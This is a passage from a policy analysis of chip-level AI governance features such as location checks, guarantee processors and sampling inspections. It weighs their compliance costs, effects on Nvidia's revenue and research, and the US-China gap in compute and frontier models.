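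Small companies would find the fixed costs harder to bear. A new American chip designer would need its own firmware and support staff, though it might share landmark servers with Nvidia. An operator that spent $25,000 a year on compliance would spend $2.50 a chip each year if it had 10,000 chips and $250 if it had 100. Under an export-only law, the smaller operator might be in Malaysia and involved in the American race against China only as a customer.

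For American developers working abroad, the compliance work depends largely on who runs the data centre. An American company that controls its own chips could use the written statement that the Act allows. A developer renting from a foreign neocloud could not sign such a statement, because the neocloud controls the chips. The neocloud would need audits, location checks or the Secretary's approval as a reliable company. But it will soon have to run Fleet Intelligence under Nvidia's own rule, so the Act might add more legal risk than technical work.

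American developers at home have the most to lose from a universal mandate that delays a new chip. In the example of the late chip, they spend the same amount each quarter whether they get 1 unit of computing power or 2, so the chipmaker's revenue does not change and the developers bear the whole loss. Nvidia would therefore have a weaker financial reason than the developers to avoid the delay, unless its customers could hold back their spending or buy from a Western rival whose chip was ready on time.

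## Design choices that lower the cost

Designers can often reduce problems such as a three-month delay to a new chip, or encryption that slows a training run by a tenth, by choosing a different design. Legislators can also reduce the burden through their decisions about what to require, when and from whom. But nearly all of these choices sacrifice something, most often the ability to catch determined cheaters.

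### Reusing what the chip already contains

A modern AI chip holds a secret identity key. Many also have secure boot, a start-up check that rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and small processors for internal management tasks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 such processors. Some of these processors run a management system that can access everything in the chip, including its memory.

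New firmware for these parts could run a location check or require a licence without the delay of a redesign. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could then periodically ask exporters or users for a timing check, so the chips would not need to respond to messages continuously.

The new feature inherits any flaws in the old parts. Engineers built chip security mostly to protect the owner from thieves and hackers, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that under a mandate the owner may be the attacker, and would have the chip for years. A weakness in one chip is probably in every chip of the same model, and a firmware update cannot repair a fault in the silicon. Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm that firmware on a secret design does only what Nvidia claims, which would be a problem for any treaty with China.

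Reusing existing hardware is less convincing as a way to measure how much computing a chip has done. Chips already have counters that help engineers find bugs, and a government could read them to check whether training stays within a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the cheapest way to measure computing on the chip, but also the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters were not designed to resist tampering.

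### Putting the checks beside the chip

A separate processor leaves the AI chip free to do its own work. It can also be small and simple, work with several makes of chip, and have a published design that outsiders can inspect. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described a prototype, then under construction from off-the-shelf parts, that would cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend the prototype to meet their full security requirements, so the price is only a rough guide to the cost of a finished version.

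The processor can monitor only data that passes through it or that it can read from the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the network card, because large training runs have to send data between servers. But in Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 chips in one rack exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. A job that fitted inside the rack could therefore go undetected unless the card could also read the chips' memory. This gap is tolerable if the aim is to find frontier training runs, which need thousands of chips.

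A network card also has to keep up with the chips. Modern cards handle up to 800 gigabits a second, and each faster generation might require a new version. Replacing networking hardware would be costly for large cloud companies that have built their own.

A server's management module, which monitors things like power use, would be easier to replace and would not delay data. But because it is off the main data path, an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

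If the processor is a separate part, someone could divert AI chips before the factory adds it. Pairing the two cryptographically would prevent a diverted chip from running without its processor, but the chipmaker would then have to change the AI chip, which would reduce the saving.

### Checking a sample

Inspecting every chip is expensive when each inspection needs a person, but an inspector can check a random sample instead. Suppose a share *p* of the chips would fail because they are missing or someone has tampered with them. If the inspector picks *n* chips independently at random, they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

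If smugglers have taken 2 per cent of 100,000 exported chips, an inspector who checks 150 at random has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). That is 0.15 per cent of the work of checking them all. The same 150 checks would do about as well with a million chips if the same share were missing. But if only 0.1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

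The formula assumes that the inspector picks chips from the whole fleet, which may mean a lot of travel. Suppose the 100,000 chips should be split equally among 50 data centres, but one is empty. An inspector who checks 15 chips at each of ten sites still makes 150 checks, but has only a 20 per cent chance of visiting the empty site. A remote location check avoids this problem because a message costs about the same wherever the chip is. Officials could use remote checks widely and save visits for sites that look suspicious.

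The check must also reliably detect bad chips. If it recognises one only half the time, the chance of discovery in the first example falls from 95 to 78 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). Running more checks does not help if a cheat can fool the check every time.

Surprise makes inspecting a sample of chips more useful and adds little expense. An operator who knew the date and the chips in advance would have time to prepare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random set of chips by their identification numbers, often at short notice, and examine them for tampering.

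*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies sampling to workload verification. Chips would log fingerprints of the models they trained, and inspectors would need to find only one chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run. A developer could use fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then sample each chip more often, so the developer's chance of escaping detection would rise by less than 5 per cent. The paper estimates that a bureaucracy about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor runs of 10²⁵ operations or more. Sampling would greatly reduce the work chips have to do, but data centres would have to admit inspectors.

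Sampling can also reduce computing work. Petrie and Aarne estimate, very roughly, that encrypting and authenticating everything an H100 sends to its neighbours would take the equivalent of 3 per cent of its computing power. They suggest that a guarantee processor could authenticate a random selection of messages instead. Checking one in ten would cut the 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, and the processor would still have a 96 per cent chance of catching someone who altered 30 messages (1 − 0.9³⁰). However, sampling leaves the data unencrypted, and Petrie and Aarne warn that it makes the whole system's security much harder to reason about.

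### Installing a feature and leaving it off

O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel already sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. Chips could similarly ship with a governance feature that stays off until a law or treaty requires it. If a feature with a 5 per cent overhead stayed off for three years, the owner of 100,000 chips would keep 15,000 chip-years of computing (100,000 × 0.05 × 3). Leaving it off would not reduce the cost of the engineering or any extra parts.

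Buyers would want to know who could switch the feature on. Petrie and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. If only the owner can activate the feature, it is harmless, and it could still help a developer prove something about a training run, though it would do nothing about a developer who refused to. If Washington alone can activate it, a cautious foreign buyer will treat it as already on.

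A quorum is the obvious compromise, and Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for more important changes. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures.

An owner who dislikes a new rule can decline the firmware update that enforces it. To prevent this, the chip must already need a regular licence that only up-to-date firmware can use. With three-month licences, an owner could hold out for three months at most. But this means a feature that owners can't refuse is never completely dormant. Its licensing system has to run from the first day, with whatever risk of a missed renewal that brings.

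Giving owners a permanent right to return to a basic rule also has a drawback, because nobody could fix a security flaw in that rule without the owner's cooperation.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes location checks that are always on and chips that will not work without them. That would turn a check that only reports into a restriction that can stop a chip, which raises the same worries about reliability and sabotage as an off-switch. But if a feature were left off for years, its faults would appear in every data centre at once on the day somebody activated it. Running it for one day a month would expose many of them earlier. If the feature uses 5 per cent of the chips' computing power while it runs, that schedule would use about 0.17 per cent overall.

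### What the law requires, and from whom

A performance standard tells companies what result to achieve and lets them choose the method. For example, a law could require companies to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering within 90 days that 2 per cent of a shipment has gone missing. A large cloud company might meet this standard with cameras and stock checks, while a reseller might use location checks. The Chip Security Act partly follows this approach by accepting several methods. But without a numerical target, the cheapest method that qualifies could be paperwork that doesn't detect missing chips.

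Phased deadlines reduce the risk of delaying a chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an international agreement on chips that would start with unique identification numbers and a registry, then add records of who holds each chip and random audits, and only then add hardware features. A law could also limit hardware requirements to chips whose design began after the rules were final, so no company would have to rework a half-finished chip.

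Waiting increases the number of chips without any features, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, but those chips' share of the world's computing power can shrink quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that installed Nvidia computing power grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, chips installed before a deadline would provide 19 per cent of the total two years later (1 ÷ 2.3²). If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, they would provide 44 per cent.

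Regulating only large training runs spares small companies. Belfield notes that a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations would affect only a few companies once or twice a year, and that compliance would be a small part of what they spend. The threshold lowers the total cost of compliance but does little to answer the objection that regulation handicaps the West, because the companies above it are the ones racing against China. Developers may also divide a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verifiers could check that each model began with random settings, so that a developer could not present the continuation of one run as a new run.

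A size threshold that exempts small buyers from export controls could also exempt smugglers, who may use small shell companies. The largest buyers are easy to find and have more to lose. *The Closing Window* suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would make the chips easier to track, but chipmakers would lose some customers and renters would have less control over their work.

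Exempting domestic data centres, as the Chip Security Act does, gives American developers more protection but rules out using the system to verify a treaty. Exempting any data centre with strong physical security would extend this protection to American companies abroad. Petrie and Aarne observe that, as an extreme case, a data centre could serve as one large secure enclosure, so guards and cameras might replace a sealed case around each chip. Officials would need to ensure that exempt companies did not later sell their chips without checks.

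Governments could reward companies for building governance features into their chips by easing export licensing, as CNAS proposed. O'Gara and colleagues think regulators would need extremely high confidence in the features before relaxing existing controls on rivals. They think the features could more plausibly keep controls from being extended to more countries. A company that installs the cheapest feature should therefore expect only a modest reward.

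### From retrofits to integrated designs

Developers of a guarantee processor could start with a cheap version and improve it. Petrie and Aarne compare four versions:

| Version | What changes | When it could be in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program on the server's main processor signs a record of the work | Soonest, but no figure given | Cannot stop someone from running other software |
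| Firmware | Processors already in the AI chip get new code | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Relies on the chip's existing defences |
| Retrofit | A new network card or plug-in device, ideally in a sealed case | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Integrated | The guarantee processor is on the chip or its circuit board | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier | Needs the chipmaker's help and is harder to audit |

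Under the last estimate, chipmakers would need one to four years to add the processor to all the leading designs, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones useless for frontier work. If work began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar range of two to five years for guarantee processors and rates their feasibility as medium.

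Petrie and Aarne put the cost of an outside effort to build a working version at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to between 52 and 92 person-years, with more for advanced checks:

- 2 to 10 person-years for a case that shows signs of tampering.
- 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor.
- About 24 for a reliable record of what the chips computed.
- At least 14 for programs that compare the record with the rules.

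At $200,000 a person-year, labor comes to between $10 million and $18 million, so most of the $100 million would have to go on manufacturing, testing and setbacks. The estimate covers development but not the cost of installing the finished product in millions of servers.

Starting with software makes sense because Petrie and Aarne expect much of the work on automatic checks to carry over to later hardware. It also lets developers object to a bad rule before anyone builds it into a chip. But Petrie and Aarne hoped to have the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. A retrofit that began in 2027 and took two to four years would finish between 2029 and 2031, too late for much of that construction.

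### Cheap checks and determined opponents

The cheapest features, however, tend to be the easiest to defeat. Petrie, for example, first proposed an off-switch in firmware because it would be the fastest to deploy. But he says a sophisticated physical attack on the firmware might need to defeat only one part, so he then designed a more secure version with thousands of security blocks, which needs a new chip.

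A software agent, which is a monitoring program that runs on the customer's server, is among the cheapest options. Nvidia supplies one, Fleet Intelligence, for existing chips at no charge. The tamper-resistant enclosure proposed for guarantee processors is among the most expensive.

| | Software agent | Tamper-resistant enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| New parts | None | Case and sensors, usually with a battery |
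| Effect on cooling and repairs | Almost none | Heat must escape and technicians cannot simply open the case |
| Who controls the surroundings | The customer, who can change or remove the program | The customer, but tampering triggers a response |
| Cost of defeating each further chip | Close to zero once someone has a method | Probably high, because each case needs physical work |

Cooling is a serious problem because one Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, but repairs may be a worse one. Petrie and Aarne point out that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. An operator can swap the whole unit if a case holds one chip, but with many chips in a case, the operator must either discard good chips along with the bad one or include spares from the start.

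Even this expensive protection may fail. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the US government's highest rating for this kind of protection. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne thought a nation-state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. They did not know how much doing so would cost per device.

The cost of defeating a feature on each chip matters more than whether someone can defeat it at all. Suppose a smuggler makes an extra $10,000 on each chip. If a way around a software agent costs $2 million to develop and nothing to reuse, it pays for itself after 200 chips. If an enclosure costs $12,000 to defeat each time, smuggling loses money no matter how many chips the smuggler has. The enclosure loses this advantage if the firmware inside it has a flaw that can be exploited on every chip.

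The protection needed depends on the opponent. O'Gara and colleagues use a CNAS classification that separates those who will spend little on cheating and are very afraid of discovery, those who will spend a lot but want to stay hidden, and those who don't mind being caught. A software agent is probably enough for a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but only an enclosure that disables the chip would help against a government that openly breaks a treaty.

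Most smugglers and secret treaty violators want to stay hidden, so a cheap device can work better against them if people inspect it. A case that only shows signs of tampering is simpler than one that responds to it, and Petrie and Aarne think a version for existing data centres could be ready in one to three years. Random inspections would make large-scale tampering risky. This approach shifts part of the burden from the chip to inspectors and the data centres that have to admit them. It also works only where inspectors have access, which excludes a secret data centre in China.

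One advantage of a location check is that switching it off can alert officials. If a smuggler disables the software, the chips stop reporting their location, and officials can treat the missing report as a reason to investigate. Someone must then act on it. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes an extra chip with enforcement built in, notes that current timing checks and Nvidia's monitoring leave this step to exporters, regulators or inspectors. The chips may be gone by the time anyone visits. Officials can still refuse the buyer's next order, but that will matter far more to an established cloud company than to a shell company that never planned to order again.

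Cheap location checks are a reasonable way to make smuggling harder, especially if exporters also vet their customers, but they are a poor basis for a treaty between governments that control their own data centres and can spend years looking for a weakness. A universal mandate strong enough for such a treaty might not be cheap, even though a location check is.

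## Lost foreign sales and research budgets

Chipmakers worry more about losing customers than about losing computing work. They fear that a governance feature will make foreign buyers trust American chips less and buy fewer of them. Nvidia would then earn less and spend less on research, and a few years later its chips would be worse than they might have been. Even if every step happens, the effect can shrink from one step to the next. If a tenth of foreign customers lose trust and half of those buy elsewhere, Nvidia loses a twentieth of its foreign customers.

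### The H20 dispute

The best-known case of distrust involves the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China within American export limits. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for those sales, as the company reported to investors. In July Nvidia said Washington had assured it that the licences would come, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). At the end of that month China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced its investigation into tracking and shutdown features, according to Export Compliance Daily.

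Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It also rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature on some smartphones, because that feature is optional software that the user controls. This reply addressed the concern about shutdowns better than the one about tracking, since ordinary software can report a location. A cautious Chinese official could have believed Nvidia and still worried about what later software might report. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software now supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H20.

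The dispute shows that suspicion of tracking can become a diplomatic and commercial problem, but it is a poor guide to how other countries would react. China wants to replace foreign chips with its own, while most countries that buy Nvidia's chips have no domestic rival to promote, as China has in Huawei. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, says that China aims for at least 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by the end of the decade. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to discourage purchases from Nvidia whatever its chips contain.

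The dispute also came too late to explain the first loss of sales. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, a few days before the regulator acted. The American licence rule had already stopped those sales. Chinese distrust may have made it harder for sales to recover afterwards, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the licence rule.

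### Buyers outside China

For other countries, the critics offer predictions but no actual cases. Export Compliance Daily reported in 2025 that some technology policy experts expected a tracking requirement to raise major privacy concerns among customers, and the industry has made similar forecasts in letters to Congress. These forecasts are reasonable, but customers often buy products despite disliking a feature.

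A buyer who refuses Nvidia's chips needs another supplier. If the mandate covered all American designs, switching to another American company would not avoid it. The buyer could turn to Huawei, but only if Huawei had chips to spare after supplying China and the buyer could accept slower ones. A cloud company in Malaysia that distrusts the US government might not trust the Chinese government either.

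Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, which is close to an experiment in mandatory tracking. In TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Jensen Huang says that the company's new compliance measures will help "sustain America's ability to compete and lead". The trade associations had predicted that mandatory tracking would do the opposite. But Nvidia announced the requirement only on 30 November 2026, under heavy pressure from Congress, so it is better evidence of what the company fears from legislators than of what its customers will accept. If foreign neoclouds start switching to other suppliers in 2027, the critics will have their first real evidence.

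Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, conceding the point under questioning, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," he said. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into larger systems and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. In Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, Huang says Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls but can see very little of what happens after it sells to them.

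Visits do not always solve the problem. Huang said Nvidia had suspended shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after being unable to open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating. Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as part of the remedy, which makes sense if sales records stop at the first buyer.

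Huang also told the senators that all the major powers, including China, want the best AI chips they can get, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Such buyers would probably accept a location check. But Huang was defending his company before hostile senators, so his testimony is better evidence of how the supply chain works than of what foreign customers will accept.

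### Revenue and research without Chinese data centres

Nvidia's accounts provide a better test of whether lost sales lead to less research. The table uses the income statement that Nvidia (2026) published in August and the customer breakdown in its quarterly filing. Each April-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the July-quarter figure.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue | Revenue from customers headquartered in China |
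|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.0 billion | 9.1% | $9.7 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $4.3 billion | 9.2% | $4.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $6.3 billion | 7.7% | $4.6 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.1 billion | 7.3% | $7.9 billion |

The last column covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming cards, and counts direct customers by where they are headquartered, so it does not measure sales to data centres in China. It would include sales to a Chinese computer maker that built servers for a buyer in Europe. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero by August 2026, according to a company statement cited by The Standard.

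The first two rows show that as H20 sales stopped, revenue from customers headquartered in China fell by $5.7 billion in one quarter, but customers headquartered in the United States bought $7.2 billion more. Total revenue rose by 6 per cent and research spending by almost 8 per cent. Nvidia lost money when the H20 sales stopped, including a related charge of $4.5 billion in the April quarter, but it did not cut research.

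A year later, research spending had risen by another 64 per cent and revenue had more than doubled. Nvidia announced in November that revenue had reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter. According to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026), this forecast assumes no revenue from computing products for Chinese data centres.

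Nvidia also has a lot of money left after paying for research. In the July 2026 quarter, it made an operating profit of $63.7 billion and returned about $26 billion to shareholders, 3.7 times what it spent on research. It kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. If its other costs had stayed the same, losing about $85 billion of its $96.2 billion in sales would have wiped out the operating profit (63.7 ÷ 0.75). Investors would demand cuts long before that, but Nvidia could cut share buybacks before research.

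A more pessimistic assumption is that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. Customers headquartered outside the United States provided $36.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter. If a location check reduced those sales by 5 per cent, Nvidia would lose $1.8 billion, or 1.9 per cent of its revenue, and cut research spending by about $130 million. Its research spending grew by more than five times that amount in the same quarter. The 5 per cent is invented, but foreign sales would have to fall by more than 25 per cent to bring research spending back to the previous quarter's level.

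The claim that losing Chinese sales must leave Nvidia short of money for research looks wrong, at least for 2025 and 2026. The accounts cannot show how much Nvidia would have spent if it had kept those sales, and it might have been more. Nvidia is also unusually profitable, whereas a small Western chip designer that lost its one large customer in the Gulf might have to lay off engineers within months.

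### When chips stop being scarce

Nvidia could easily replace its Chinese customers because other buyers wanted the chips. It reported "certain supply constraints" in its filing for the July 2026 quarter, and during a shortage a company that loses one buyer can sell to another.

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and customers want 130. If buyers of 20 chips leave out of distrust, customers still want 110, so Nvidia still sells all 100. If Nvidia first expands until it can make 130, losing the same buyers cuts its sales to 110, a fall of 15 per cent. During the shortage, then, the buyers' distrust costs Nvidia nothing, except perhaps some of its power to charge high prices.

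Nvidia is spending heavily to end the shortage. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. It expects to fulfil $203 billion of these in its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027. If foreign demand fell after Nvidia had placed those orders, it could be left with parts and chips it could not sell, as happened with the H20. A mandate that took effect at the end of 2027 might therefore hurt Nvidia much more than one that took effect during the shortage.

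The effect of losing China is also a poor guide to the effect of losing several other markets at once. In July 2026, according to The Standard, Nvidia said that proposed restrictions on Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business". Nvidia's accounts don't show how much it depends on each region. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of the July quarter's revenue, but many servers assembled by Taiwanese companies end up elsewhere.

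Even so, Nvidia could lose a lot of foreign sales and remain large. Customers headquartered in the United States bought $60.1 billion of its products in that quarter, more than its worldwide revenue a year earlier. Some of those customers put the chips in data centres abroad or use them to serve foreign customers, so their orders could fall too if foreign governments turned against American technology.

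### From research spending to later chips

Less research spending would probably lead to worse chips eventually, but it is hard to estimate how much worse. Nvidia's research budget also pays for work on gaming, cars, robots and software. Cutting a weak project in one of those areas might not affect its AI chips, while losing a few experienced chip designers could do a lot of damage and save very little money.

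Nvidia's newest chip generation, Vera Rubin, shows no obvious harm from the loss of Chinese sales. Tom's Hardware reports that it brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments and that Nvidia called it the fastest product launch in the company's history. This evidence is limited because, if a major redesign takes two to three years, engineers did much of the work on Rubin before April 2025. Chips that reach customers in 2028 or later will be a better test, though many other things will have changed by then.

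### Huawei's side of the market

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that chip companies need customers around the world to cover the high cost of developing each generation of chips. "U.S. markets alone are simply not large enough", it says, to support globally competitive technology firms. The warning was sensible in spring 2025, but it is hard to apply to Nvidia now that its American customers spend $60.1 billion in three months.

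Brookings argues that a shortage of American chips in China helps Huawei even if Nvidia's research budget doesn't shrink, because it gives Huawei more customers and a stronger reason to invest. Huawei also sells phones and other devices throughout Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which could help it persuade companies there to use its AI chips. Brookings thinks American chips will remain the usual choice while they are clearly better, but if Huawei's become almost as good, whole countries might choose Huawei for everything. Small annoyances such as location checks would then matter more, because customers who accept them to get a much faster chip may not accept them for one that is only slightly faster.

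This is the stronger version of the market-share argument, because the handicap objection is about the West's position relative to China. If Huawei's research grew faster than Nvidia's, that position could weaken even while Nvidia's grew every year. But Huawei does not depend only on sales. ITIF says the Chinese government created a semiconductor investment fund of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, after similar funds in 2014 and 2019. With that much public money available, a few extra orders from Malaysia would probably speed up the improvement of Chinese chips only modestly.

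ITIF's history of Huawei's chips has a similar weakness as evidence. TSMC made the Ascend 910 in Taiwan in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 was making a slightly better version. ITIF concludes that the controls accelerated China's efforts. They may have, but we can't tell from this history how good Huawei's chips would be if the company had kept access to TSMC's factories. ITIF supports controls on chipmaking equipment, which it thinks slow China down much more effectively than bans on chips.

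Both texts are about export bans, which affect sales differently from a governance feature such as a location check. A ban stops American chip sales to every customer it covers, whereas a location check stops sales only to customers who refuse it. If a country would have bought 100,000 Nvidia chips, a ban would lose all 100,000 sales, while a check that one customer in twenty refuses would lose about 5,000 if the customers are of similar size. The check would do as much damage as the ban only if nearly every customer refused it or the country's government prohibited tracked chips.

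The difference is especially large in China, where Nvidia has almost no data-centre sales left to lose to a location check. If Washington allowed those sales again, a location check would put them at risk, since China's Cyberspace Administration has already investigated one Nvidia chip over suspected tracking.

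## What falling behind China would mean

Critics who say that a mandate on Western chips alone would make the West fall behind China can mean any of four things: less total computing power, weaker frontier models, slower use of AI in the economy and armed forces, or a smaller share of world markets. Nvidia's loss of almost all its Chinese data-centre sales in 2025 and 2026 hurt the West on market share but may have helped it on computing power, because Chinese developers ended up with fewer chips. A mandated chip feature could likewise do real harm on one measure and none on another.

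The West's lead is easiest to judge as the time China would need to reach where the West is now. Most published figures instead give the age of the American models that the best Chinese model now matches. The two numbers are the same if both countries improve at the same steady rate. If China were speeding up, it would get there in less time than the published lag.

### Total computing power

Supporters of export controls usually care most about computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else that AI needs, including data, research talent and electricity generation. Analysts measure a country's computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each, and often express the total as the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same work.

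Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That was less than any one of the top American cloud companies owned, and China's share had been falling. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes a figure of about 11 per cent from Epoch's data, but that figure is China's share of the chips' electricity use, measured in gigawatts. Both figures can be right, because a country with less efficient chips needs more electricity to do the same work.

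McGuire compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei. He expected the best American chip's advantage over Huawei's best to grow from fivefold to 17-fold by the second half of 2027. In his middle scenario, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, with under 3 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. In his most generous scenario, it makes two million, with about 4 per cent. Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, which is close to the pace of the middle scenario.

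Even at 4 per cent of Nvidia's present level, Huawei's output of computing power would have to grow 25-fold to reach it, which would take almost three years if output tripled every year (ln 25 ÷ ln 3). But Huawei is not China's only source of computing power, and Chinese developers can use chips they do not own. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposes tighter chip controls, cites a Reuters report that ByteDance was working with a Malaysian cloud company on a project with about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Epoch's ownership figures would not count such chips as China's.

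If overhead took up 5 per cent of the computing work of every chip outside Chinese ownership, China's share of the world's usable computing power would rise from 5 per cent to about 5.25 per cent (5 ÷ (5 + 95 × 0.95)). An overhead of 20 per cent would raise it to about 6.2 per cent. The West would lose a great deal of computing in absolute terms, but China would still be far behind.

### Frontier models

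Most headlines about the race are about the best models. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a well-known coding ranking run by Arena. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the latest developments showed the United States should not slow AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. He might consider a mandate that slowed American training runs excessive.

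The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government office, has tested several Chinese models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks, or sets of test problems, in cyber attack, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method treats models like pupils sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is:

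p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and problem difficulties that best fit all the results, then finds when the leading American model had the same ability as the Chinese one. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solved a problem half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

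CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked as good as American models only two months old. The choice of tests matters partly because some are now too easy to separate the best models. On one mathematics test, GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent and DeepSeek scored 97. On a private software test that neither company had seen, GPT-5.5 scored 78 and DeepSeek scored 44.

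CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have looked at the results and then picked the tests that favored American models. But it works for the US government, and the US is one of the competitors. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects a political agenda and notes that an index from Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's results show a widening one. The two sources disagree about the trend, but an eight-month gap in April could be right in either case.

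Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber attack it matched a model only four months old. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, had also found uneven results among earlier Chinese models, which did much better on public tests than on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports his suggestion that Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

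A small percentage difference between the scores of American and Chinese models can represent a lot of time, because the percentage depends on the scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a difference of 5 per cent. Epoch AI calculates that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 7.4-point difference represents more than six months of progress.

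Kimi K3 is the best evidence that the gap between American and Chinese AI is very small. Axios judged in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in a report that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce summarised that report in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, whose headline puts the gap at a couple of weeks. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models.

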